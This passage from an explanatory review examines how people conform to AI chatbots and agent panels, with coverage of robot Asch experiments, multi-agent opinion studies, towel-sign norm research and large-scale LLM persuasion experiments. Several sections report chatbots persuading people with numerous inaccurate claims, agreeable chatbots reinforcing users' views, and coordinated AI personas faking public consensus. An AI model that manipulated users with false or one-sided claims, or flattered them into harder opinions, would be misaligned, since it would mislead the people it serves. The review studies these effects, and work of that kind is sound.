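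Lee and colleagues also found that people who felt more socially excluded conformed less to the AI opinions, while feeling excluded was unrelated to conformity with the human opinions. If people followed an AI to feel accepted, one might expect those who felt more excluded to conform more. The result is only a correlation, but it fits the view that people treat an AI mainly as a source of information.

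### Can a machine make disagreement uncomfortable?

Experiments on conformity to robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports that Brandstetter and colleagues recreated Asch's experiment with robots in 2014 and found no significant conformity. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) found that adults yielded to human peers but not to robots, whereas children aged seven to nine did yield to robots. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues) used a subjective game instead of Asch's line comparisons and found conformity among its 63 participants. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) summarises the field as finding that robots influence people less than humans do on simple perceptual tasks, but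 more strongly when the answer is uncertain.

Zhong and colleagues tried to measure normative influence without a visible group. They told participants that every symptom and every adviser was right two times in three, so each should double the odds of the diagnosis it favours. If a person gives a piece of evidence a weight of β, it multiplies the odds by 2^β, and the correct weight is 1. Participants gave human advice a weight of 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, so a human adviser doubled the odds and an AI multiplied them by about 1.8. They gave their own evidence a weight of 1.41. Zhong and colleagues interpret the greater weight given to human advice as normative influence, but participants may instead have doubted the AI's stated accuracy. The difference between human and AI advice disappeared in a second study in which the advisers' accuracy varied.

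The best evidence that a single AI can exert normative pressure comes from experiments with paid online workers. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 workers image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help. Many still followed wrong recommendations from an AI, and discomfort at disagreeing with it explained part of the effect. In an earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, workers followed clearly wrong algorithmic advice on 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks. By comparison, participants facing a single opponent in Asch's experiments made errors on 3.6 per cent of trials.

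Liel and Zalmanson attribute this pressure to the authority that workplaces and other institutions give to algorithms. A worker may assume that whoever set the task wants him to use the recommendation, and may follow it to satisfy an employer who isn't present. Someone who asks a chatbot for private advice has no employer to satisfy. The workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences.

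## One, three or five chatbots: whether numbers add influence

Several recent studies use machines instead of a human group, and vary how many there are or how much they agree. If influence grows with numbers, someone who consults a single chatbot should be influenced less than someone who consults several.

### The same arguments from more speakers

Song and colleagues recruited 94 people online to discuss whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. Each participant chatted with one, three or five AI agents, while another agent acted as host. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. Every group read the same scripted arguments in the same order. A single agent made all of them, while three or five agents took turns, so any difference between the groups should come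 from the number of speakers.

Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. Song and colleagues calculated how far each person had moved towards the agents' position, and also how much more extreme the opinion had become:

ΔP = |O_after − 3.5| − |O_before − 3.5|

Here O is the rating and 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale, so a positive ΔP means polarisation.

When the agents disagreed with the participant, talking to three moved people 0.51 points towards the agents' view. Talking to one moved them 0.16 points away, a shift too small to distinguish from no change. Five agents had no reliable advantage over one. Song and colleagues suspect this was because of reactance, a tendency to resist when one feels pushed, but they didn't measure it. The number of agents mattered for only one of the two topics, video games.

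The results for agreement are harder to interpret. One agreeing agent made opinions more extreme by an average of 0.25 points, three by 0.13 and five by 0.58. Only the difference between three and five was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agreement from several agents has a larger effect than agreement from one, although Song and colleagues conclude that several agents polarise people more.

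The single agent's 0.25 is more than three standard errors above zero, with 31 people and a standard deviation of 0.38, so one agreeing agent may have hardened opinions on its own. But there was no control group without a chat, and people might have become firmer just by spelling out their views.

The results on the two measures also differ unexpectedly. For someone who starts on the agents' side and stays there, moving towards the agents is the same as becoming more extreme, so going from 4.5 to 5 counts as 0.5 on both measures. Yet the number of agents affected polarisation and had no detectable effect on movement towards the agents. Some participants may have crossed the midpoint, which can raise ΔP while taking them away from the agents. Song and colleagues also used a different statistical test for each measure, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

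The pressure people felt rose more clearly with the number of agents. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, people with five agents averaged 3.83 when discussing cars, compared with 3.13 for those with one. For video games, the averages were 3.72 and 2.92. In written answers, 3 per cent of people with one agent mentioned pressure, compared with 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five. One participant compared the five agents to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". People rarely felt excluded when the agents agreed with them. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the other two, and its younger members tended to report more pressure, so age may account for some of the rise.

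Ratings of informational influence didn't differ significantly with the number of agents, and adding agents didn't make the arguments seem more convincing. Song and colleagues think people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, so extra agents add pressure without adding evidence.

### Advisers with a known accuracy

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of AI advisers on questions that, unlike opinions about video games, have correct answers. Each of the 348 participants judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Participants answered, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and then answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of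 the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

The comparison of one, three and five advisers involved 260 of the participants. On income, final accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. On dating, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers didn't significantly beat one on any task.

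In principle, larger panels could have given more accurate advice. If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority in a panel of three would have been right 78 per cent of the time, and in a panel of five, 84 per cent. But all the models were trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same errors, and participants didn't always follow the majority.

Larger panels didn't make people switch answers significantly more often either. Agreement within the panel mattered much more. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

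| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 84 | 56 | 63 |
| Three advisers, one dissenting | 44 | 28 | 35 |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 88 | 67 | 65 |
| Five advisers, one dissenting | 74 | 38 | 42 |
| Five advisers, two dissenting | 30 | 21 | 28 |

Each question had only two possible answers, so when most of the panel disagreed with a participant, any dissenting adviser backed the participant's first answer, like the partner in Asch's experiments. In panels of five, one such ally significantly reduced switching, by roughly two fifths on the reoffending questions and one third on the dating questions. The smaller drop on the income questions could be due to chance.

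It is partly reasonable to switch less often when an adviser dissents, because dissent is evidence. If errors are independent, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each vote against divides them by the same number. Only the margin counts, so a vote of four to one should be as convincing as three to zero. But people switched less often at four to one on all three tasks. The comparison is rough, because different people saw the two panels and the errors weren't fully independent, but it hints that unanimity persuades people more than the evidence justifies.

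People were more likely to keep their first answer when one adviser agreed with it, whether that answer was right or wrong. Among people with three income advisers, those whose first answer was right kept it 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers wrongly disagreed, and 60 per cent of the time when one sided with them. Those whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when all three advisers corrected them, and 46 per cent of the time when one backed their mistake.

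Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that agreement among AI advisers works as information, contrary to what Song and colleagues found. Both results could be right, because a person's income is a matter of fact and a second opinion on it can be a real check. The presentation also differed. Song's agents chatted as a group and praised each other's points, while Tsuchiya and Baba's participants read a series of separate predictions. These participants reported little pressure, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those with more advisers didn't report significantly more. For the remaining 88 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, which didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance on the advisers.

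### Panels that oppose, support or change sides

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of chatbots at three and varied how many opposed the participant. Their 127 British and American participants went through four rounds of discussion. In the majority condition, all three chatbots opposed the participant. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two were supportive. The diffusion condition began with the same split, but the two supporters changed sides in rounds three and four. Everyone discussed one question of values or preference, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family.

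On factual claims, the unanimous majority produced the largest changes of opinion, but Lee and Lee measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so people who moved away from the chatbots' view counted as much as people who were persuaded. The direction of change didn't differ reliably between conditions. The share of people who switched sides on factual claims at some point was 46 per cent in the majority condition, 26 per cent in the minority condition and 37 per cent when dissent spread, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions of value, only about one person in ten switched sides in any condition.

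The coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model imply that, on factual claims, people moved an average of about 12 points away from their first answer, on a 100-point scale, when three chatbots opposed them, and about 13 points when one opposed them and two supported them. These averages are very noisy, so they are only weak evidence that the two supporters gave no protection. The minority and diffusion groups had identical panels for the first two rounds, yet they were already about 11 points apart after the first.

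Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy in the minority condition, where two of the three supported them, than in the majority condition. But a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), reports that some people dismissed the supportive chatbots as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. If users notice that a chatbot routinely agrees with them, they may treat its agreement as much weaker evidence that they are right.

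Three bots that agree can also move people toward their answers. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (Olah and Erdey, 2026), 72 students at Heidelberg University answered general-knowledge and economic-policy questions alone, then again after seeing the answers of three bots. Olah and Erdey told the students in the instructions that the others were bots, but gave the bots nicknames, computer-generated faces and short delays before answering. On general knowledge, students made 63 per cent of the possible switches to the bots' answers, after subtracting switches away from them. On economic policy, they moved 23 per cent of the way to the bots' position.

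Some students saw bots whose policy answers leaned the opposite way from their own, while others saw bots that gave a more extreme version of their own view. Students moved towards the bots about as far in both cases, although the sample was small for detecting a difference. Afterwards, 90 per cent described the other players without calling them bots. Neither this experiment nor Lee and Lee's compared a panel with a single machine, so they show that a panel can influence people but not how much of that influence comes from the number of machines.

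### Whether people count sources or repetitions

A second source should make a claim more credible only if it adds information to the first. Research on human sources suggests that people often don't check whether it does.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of five homeowners in New Jersey. Some students read one statement in favour of preserving open land. Others read three, either from three homeowners or all from the same one. All the students then estimated the group's support on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.66 after one statement, 5.43 after three from the same person and 6.22 after three from different people. Repetition by one person therefore raised the estimate about half as much as statements from two more people did.

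The students also estimated how many homeowners in the whole state agreed. Their estimates averaged 57 per cent after one statement, 66 per cent after three from one person and 72 per cent after three from different people. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so confusion about the speakers doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity, arguing that an opinion that comes to mind easily feels common, even if only one person made it familiar. In Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007), Weaver says the effect was strongest among people who didn't already know anything about the group's preferences.

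In a second experiment, 60 students read employees' opinions on whether a company should hire a chief executive from outside. Three statements from one employee raised the students' estimate of group support from 4.15 to 6.05, while three from different employees raised it to 5.60. In both this experiment and the first, each additional statement also gave a slightly different reason, so some of the effect may come from the additional arguments rather than repetition alone. Weaver and colleagues report the repetition effect in six experiments.

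Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied the reverse case, in which several voices depend on one source. They gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same expert, and both groups also read one pessimistic article. A comparison group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. On a scale from 0 to 100, four experts raised confidence in the optimistic forecast by 15 points over the comparison group, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13.

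Journalists may check their experts before quoting them, so trusting four articles that share one source isn't necessarily foolish. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays by students, who had no expertise, and gave every group the same facts. The increases were 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a shared one. When another 240 people had to identify the sources before giving their opinion, the increases were 14 and 11. Separate sources produced the larger increase all three times, but the difference was never significant, so people may discount a shared source slightly. They did discount it properly when the claim was about something a witness could see directly.

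These repeated results come from the original teams, and all the sources were human. The results still suggest that anyone who controls many AI accounts could make one opinion look like many. Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* describes a warning in *Science* that coordinated AI personas could counterfeit social proof this way.

### What several similar sources are worth

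A short calculation shows how much weight similar sources deserve. Suppose n advisers each estimate a quantity, such as the number of dots in a picture. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent advisers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

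m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five advisers count as five independent advisers if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and as one if they always make the same errors (r = 1). The table shows some cases in between.

| Correlation between errors | Three advisers | Five advisers | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Copies of a chatbot are equivalent to at most 1/r independent sources, where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.8, five copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources, and a thousand copies to less than 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since none of these experiments reports such a correlation. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and is a rough guide for yes-or-no answers.

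The formula also leaves out any bias the advisers share. If every chatbot leans towards what the user has just said, averaging their answers doesn't remove that bias. Someone who asks three companies' chatbots whether he was right to walk out of a family dinner may get three approvals and learn little more than he would from one. He could check better by describing the dinner without saying which person he was.

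### One chatbot that agrees many times

Ten approving replies from one chatbot in the same conversation come close to the extreme case in which r is 1, because the same model produces each reply with the user's opinion already in the conversation. A later reply deserves almost no additional weight unless it contains new facts or a new argument.

Users will probably give a chatbot's repeated agreement some weight, even though it comes from a single source. Repetition influenced the students in Weaver's study even when they knew that only one person had spoken. Similarly, a user who spends an evening discussing a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot may begin to feel that most people would take his side. But the students were estimating what others thought, and a user's confidence in his own opinion might not rise as much.

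Repetition can also become tiresome. One of Lee and Lee's participants complained that the chatbots "kept saying the same thing". A chatbot could avoid this problem by finding new wording and a new reason each time, much as Weaver's repeated speaker did.

The single agent in Song and colleagues' experiment made every argument that three or five agents made in the other groups, so it was already a repeated voice. If people give a repeated voice nearly as much credit as several separate ones, perceived informational influence should hardly depend on the number of agents, which is what Song and colleagues found. Their own explanation, that people dismiss additional AI agents as copies, predicts the same result. But if one chatbot agrees ten times with the same arguments, it should have more effect than agreeing once if people count repetitions, and about the same effect if they discount copies.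 None of these experiments varied how many times one chatbot agreed.

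## Telling people what others do: hotel towels and persuasive chatbots

Participants in the experiments described so far could see or hear who was giving each opinion. Social proof can also come from a report about people who aren't present. A hotel guest may read that most guests reuse their towels, and a chatbot may tell a user that most people in his position would refuse to lend the money. The absent people can't see what the guest or the user does next, so such a report should influence them mainly as information.

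### The towel signs

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested such reports at a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest, on guests who didn't know they were in an experiment. In the first experiment, they put one of two signs in each of 190 bathrooms. One sign asked guests to help save the environment by reusing their towels. The other invited them to join their fellow guests, and said that almost 75 per cent of guests reused their towels when asked. The figure came from the company that supplied such signs.

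Room attendants noted whether guests who stayed at least two nights hung up a used towel on the first day they could. Among 433 cases, the reuse rate was 44.1 per cent with the sign about other guests and 35.1 per cent with the environmental sign, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Both rates were well below 75 per cent, partly because the attendants counted only one day and ignored towels on door hooks.

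The second experiment covered 1,595 cases and compared the environmental sign with four signs about other people. The towel reuse rate was 44.5 per cent for those four signs overall and 37.2 per cent for the environmental sign. The sign about guests who had stayed in the same room had the highest rate, at 49.3 per cent. The other three, about hotel guests in general, fellow citizens, or men and women, averaged 42.8 per cent.

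This is odd, because the previous occupants of room 313 are no better guide to behaviour than the hotel's other guests. A separate group of 53 people rated being a guest in a particular room as less important to their identity than being a hotel guest in general. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people are used to following local custom and do so even when it gives them no extra information. Another possibility is that sharing something uncommon creates a bond. If either explanation is right, a chatbot could make a norm more persuasive by citing a group whose circumstances match the user's, such as "people who have lent money to a brother before".

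Neither experiment included a room without a sign. The results therefore show how much better a report about others worked than an environmental appeal, but not how it would compare with no sign at all.

### Replications in other hotels

Later experiments had mixed results. *Using normative social influence to promote conservation among hotel guests* (Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski, 2008) found that printed messages about norms could increase towel reuse at an American resort. But *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) reports that telling guests what others did had no effect by itself at that resort, even with almost 400 observations per condition. It worked only when combined with a statement of what guests approved of.

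Bohner and Schlüter also describe an experiment by Reese, Loew and Steffgen in Austrian and Swiss resorts. Guests used 1.05 towels a day after reading about people in the same room, 1.63 after reading about hotel guests in general, and 1.32 after an ordinary environmental appeal. Guests again used fewer towels after the same-room message than after the general one, but messages about other guests had no overall advantage over the appeal.

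Bohner and Schlüter's first experiment, at a German four-star hotel, covered 724 cases. The reuse rate was 81.9 per cent with signs about other guests and 82.3 per cent overall, so the norm gave no advantage. Same-room signs did significantly worse than general ones, at 78.0 per cent. Local people had guessed beforehand that 46 per cent of hotel guests reuse their towels, so the signs' figure of 75 per cent should have been news to many. But the hotel's guests were already reusing towels at a higher rate than that, which left little room for improvement. In a second hotel, with 204 cases, signs with the norm and signs with the standard appeal both did better than no sign, but the norm again had no advantage over the standard appeal.

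Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results*, combined seven of these studies. They found a Bayes factor of 36.89, meaning that the results were about 37 times as likely if norm messages increased reuse as if they had no effect. Van der Linden and Chryst (2017), in *No Need for Bayes Factors*, summarised the same data more simply. About 50 per cent of guests reused their towels without the norm message and 56 per cent with it. Their 95 per cent interval for the difference was 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

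Both analyses treated the guests as if they had all stayed in one hotel. Carlsson et al. (2017) objected that this can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 80 per cent of guests in one hotel reuse their towels and 40 per cent in another, whichever sign they see. Each hotel has 100 guests, but the first shows the norm sign to 75 of them and the second to 50. Pooling the guests gives a reuse rate of 64 per cent with the norm sign and 53 per cent without it, although the sign changed nobody's behaviour.

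The distortion was small in the real data. Carlsson et al. put the pooled effect at a log odds ratio of 0.226 instead of 0.247, which means the odds of reuse were about 1.25 times as high under the norm sign as under the standard sign. If half the guests reuse their towels under the standard sign, about 56 per cent would do so under the norm sign, which is close to van der Linden and Chryst's estimate.

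The strength of the evidence changed more. If the effect is the same in every hotel, the Bayes factor is between 7 and 12, which still favours an effect. Allowing the effect to vary between hotels, even slightly, can make the evidence inconclusive. Some variation seems likely, given how differently the German and American guests behaved.

### The dispute over publication bias

The towel signs are an example of a nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or paying anyone. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 estimates of nudges' effects and found an average of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high.

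Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages several corrections for this bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, 2026) applied a similar method to 144 estimates from 91 field studies of environmental behaviour. In the table, positive numbers mean an effect in the intended direction.

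| Interventions | Average d before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Nudges that provide information (Maier and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| All environmental interventions (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons with other people (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Towel reuse (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

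If half the guests would reuse a towel anyway, an effect of 0.02 means about one more guest in a hundred. But the 95 per cent interval for towels reaches 0.23, or roughly ten more guests in a hundred, so the corrected figure doesn't rule out Goldstein and colleagues' result. The 18 towel estimates were grouped by behaviour, so some of them may not test norm messages.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what the corrected averages mean. The models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies many negative effects, and because few appear in the literature, the models count the rest as unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would also fit the data. Under Maier and colleagues' own model, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

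The average across all nudges also combines very different interventions. One of the largest effects in the collection comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more because the portions were bigger. The towel and comparison results are a better guide to the effect of telling people what others do, but the disagreement about them is harder to settle. Carlsson et al. found no sign of publication bias in the seven towel studies, while Hardaker and colleagues' correction depends almost entirely on a model that treats large effects in small studies as a warning sign. When Hardaker and colleagues excluded models of that type, their evidence for no average effect across all environmental interventions disappeared.

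The fourth prediction, that telling people what others do changes their behaviour modestly, therefore looks more like an upper limit on the effect. If the published towel studies are representative, six percentage points is a reasonable estimate, but the true average could be close to zero.

### Norms and facts in political persuasion

A chatbot can say much more than a bathroom sign, and can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far 19 models shifted the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on an issue, talked to a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

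Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Five others called for facts and evidence, storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, techniques from parliamentary debates, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the person's views before arguing. Another described all the strategies and let the model choose. The norms instruction was to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position.

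Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models given a basic instruction with no particular strategy. Averaged across studies, the advantage was 2.29 points. No other instruction, including the one to appeal to norms, gained more than 1.37 points over the basic one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

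This is an imperfect test of social proof, because a model that appeals to norms will usually give other reasons as well, and a model with the basic instruction may also mention what most people think. Still, if reports about other people were powerfully persuasive, a model that focused on them should have had a clearer advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of 0.30 points, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. They randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled replies may have contributed. Because an AI can produce facts faster than any person, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that it might surpass even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades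 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI can outdo experts in written conversations.

In a companion study of voters, the models also relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, according to its abstract in the announcement *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*. But the advantage of facts may not hold for every model. Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the effect of telling a model to use information depended heavily on the model. The models still outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

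### The cost in accuracy

The chatbots' factual claims persuaded people even though many were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent as accurate when GPT-4o was told to use facts and 78 per cent otherwise. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly.

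In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims, and 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16.0 per cent were inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group, compared with about one across all conversations.

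The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. That test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. People seem to have responded to the amount of supporting information, often without being able to tell which parts were wrong.

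### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Political opinions on unfamiliar issues may be easy to change, but conspiracy theories are a harder case because believers often hold them firmly and know many arguments for them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

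Each participant talked with a single chatbot, with no group to back it up and no audience. In Asch's experiments, a lone opponent who only stated an answer had almost no effect. But the chatbot could address the specific evidence a believer had given, which a general rebuttal often misses. *Just the Facts* (2026), a later paper on how these dialogues work, emphasizes facts.

A chatbot that can argue people out of a false belief might also argue them into one. The political experiments give reason to expect this, since the models argued for whichever position the researchers chose and persuaded people with claims that were often inaccurate. A false position might still be harder to defend when the user knows the subject or can look up the facts.

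### Watching an AI change its mind

Social proof can also come from watching someone else be persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba tested whether a machine can provide this kind of social proof. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and an AI tried to persuade each of them to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first AI tried to persuade it too.

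Yuu expressed scepticism at first. In two groups it accepted the advice in the third of five turns, and in another it kept expressing scepticism to the end. Some participants had five turns of small talk with Yuu before the persuasion began. Sasaki and Inaba measured attitude change on a five-point scale. The differences they report imply these results relative to the group with no second AI.

| Yuu's behaviour | Small talk first | Difference in attitude change |
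|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | Yes | +0.27 |
| Accepted the advice | No | −0.16 |
| Held out | Yes | −0.36 |

Among people who had made small talk with Yuu, those who saw it accept the advice changed their attitudes 0.63 points more than those who saw it hold out. Sasaki and Inaba conclude that an AI's change of mind can make people conform. But only the group that saw Yuu hold out differed significantly from the group without Yuu. The clearest result is therefore that people were persuaded less when Yuu held out. It remains uncertain whether seeing Yuu accept the advice made people more likely to be persuaded.

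Yuu's resistance resembles the partner's in Asch's experiments. As long as Yuu doubted the advice, a participant who also doubted it had support. When Yuu gave in, that support disappeared, and participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the same turn. Part of this rise closed an existing gap, because before the third turn participants had been less accepting than people who talked to the persuader alone. Participants also rated their acceptance of each turn only after the conversation, when they already knew how it had ended.

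Among people who saw Yuu accept the advice, those who had chatted with it first changed their attitudes significantly more, by 0.43 points. The small talk was about exercise, sleep or cleaning, so it gave them no reason to eat better, but it did give them a chance to grow fond of Yuu. This suggests a social influence as well as an informational one.

Yuu's change of mind had no value as evidence, because Sasaki and Inaba had changed Yuu's instructions before the third turn, and GPT-4.1 wrote both Yuu's lines and the persuader's. Yuu also doesn't eat, so it had no meals to improve. If people followed Yuu anyway, they were treating a scripted reply somewhat like a fellow dieter's decision.

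### How much of the effect is argument

A single chatbot can shift people's beliefs without a group that agrees with it, and most of the evidence suggests that its arguments are the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. In the version of their article prepared for *Science*, they report that a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. With both models, the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

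The remaining third is harder to explain. A conversation contains more facts than a short message and lets the chatbot answer objections, but people may also find it awkward to keep disagreeing with a partner who has been patient with them. If politeness were the main reason, the effect should disappear soon after the conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift, so at least that part was more than politeness. The rest could have faded because people forgot the arguments.

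These experiments mostly concern chatbots that disagree with the user, so they are only indirect evidence about agreeable ones. Some of Hackenburg's participants already leaned towards the position the chatbot defended. Participants shifted by 9.4 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start shifted by 15.2, so the average for the others was below 9.4. If half the participants had disagreed, for example, the other half would have shifted by 3.6 points on average. People who already agree have less room to move on a 100-point scale, and they may know many of the arguments.

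An agreeable chatbot can still fill its replies with facts that support the user's view. Someone who believes his city should ban cars from the centre may know two arguments for the ban and hear ten more. If the number of supporting claims matters as much for supporters as it seems to for opponents, he could end up with a more extreme opinion even if the chatbot never mentions what other people think. He would also have less reason to check the claims, because he already liked the conclusion.

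## Political conversations with a chatbot that takes the user's side

The closest human equivalent to a conversation with an agreeable chatbot is a discussion among people who lean the same way. Such discussions tend to make a group's average opinion more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

The effect depends on how much people care about the topic. EBSCO's overview points out that few of the students in Asch's experiments can have cared about the length of a line. It cites a 1969 study in which Moscovici and Zavalloni found that discussion is likely to polarise people when the topic matters to them, as politics often does.

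### How like-minded groups become more extreme

Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, name the two classic explanations for why group discussion makes attitudes more extreme. The first is informational influence. Suppose two supporters of gun control each know four arguments for it, two of which they share. After a discussion, each has heard two new arguments for gun control. The second is social comparison. People like to see themselves as at least as committed as others on their side. A man who considers himself a firm supporter may find that everyone else in the room is just as firm, and take a more extreme position to stay ahead of them.

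Brauer and colleagues suspected that people also become more extreme by repeating themselves. They varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it, and found that repeatedly expressing an attitude made it more extreme.

Some group polarisation has a simpler cause. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed the experiments in *Group-Induced Extremization* and found that the shifts seemed to occur mainly when a majority faced a minority on the other side of the scale. They proposed that the minority moves to the majority's side. If five people rate a policy 6, 6, 5, 5 and 2 out of 7, their average is 4.8. If the last person moves to 5, the average rises to 5.4, although the other four haven't changed their ratings. Lamm and colleagues didn't think this explained every shift, but their explanation weakens the comparison with chatbots, since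 a user and a chatbot that agrees with him have no minority to win over.

A single chatbot can still influence a user through information, by supplying arguments for one side, probably more than a friend could. It has little influence through social comparison, because a user has little reason to measure his commitment against a program's, and no fellow supporters are there to see him fall behind. Repetition can still influence him, since he has to type out his opinion and may then elaborate on it.

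### Agreement without arguments

Baron and colleagues (1996), in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity*, found that people's opinions can harden when others simply agree with them. In the first of their four studies, college women's attraction ratings became more extreme after others agreed with them and less extreme after others contradicted them. In the second, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of the dental chair's comfort after either fellow patients or the dentist agreed with them. In the third, agreement made people more confident in their opinions and led them to give more to charity.

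The dentist is the best parallel to a chatbot because the dentist is a single source and not one of the patient's peers. The two classic explanations, competition with peers and exposure to new arguments, don't fit this case well. A patient is unlikely to compete with his dentist over who likes the chair more, and he doesn't need new arguments to judge a chair he is sitting in.

Baron and colleagues proposed that agreement made the women's ratings more extreme by raising their confidence. Their fourth study repeated the first but varied how long the women saw what they were rating. Agreement and contradiction affected confidence more when the women had only a brief look, but affected the extremity of the ratings about equally either way. A path analysis, which estimates indirect effects statistically, also suggested this sequence. The link from confidence to extremity is less certain, because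 the researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it separately.

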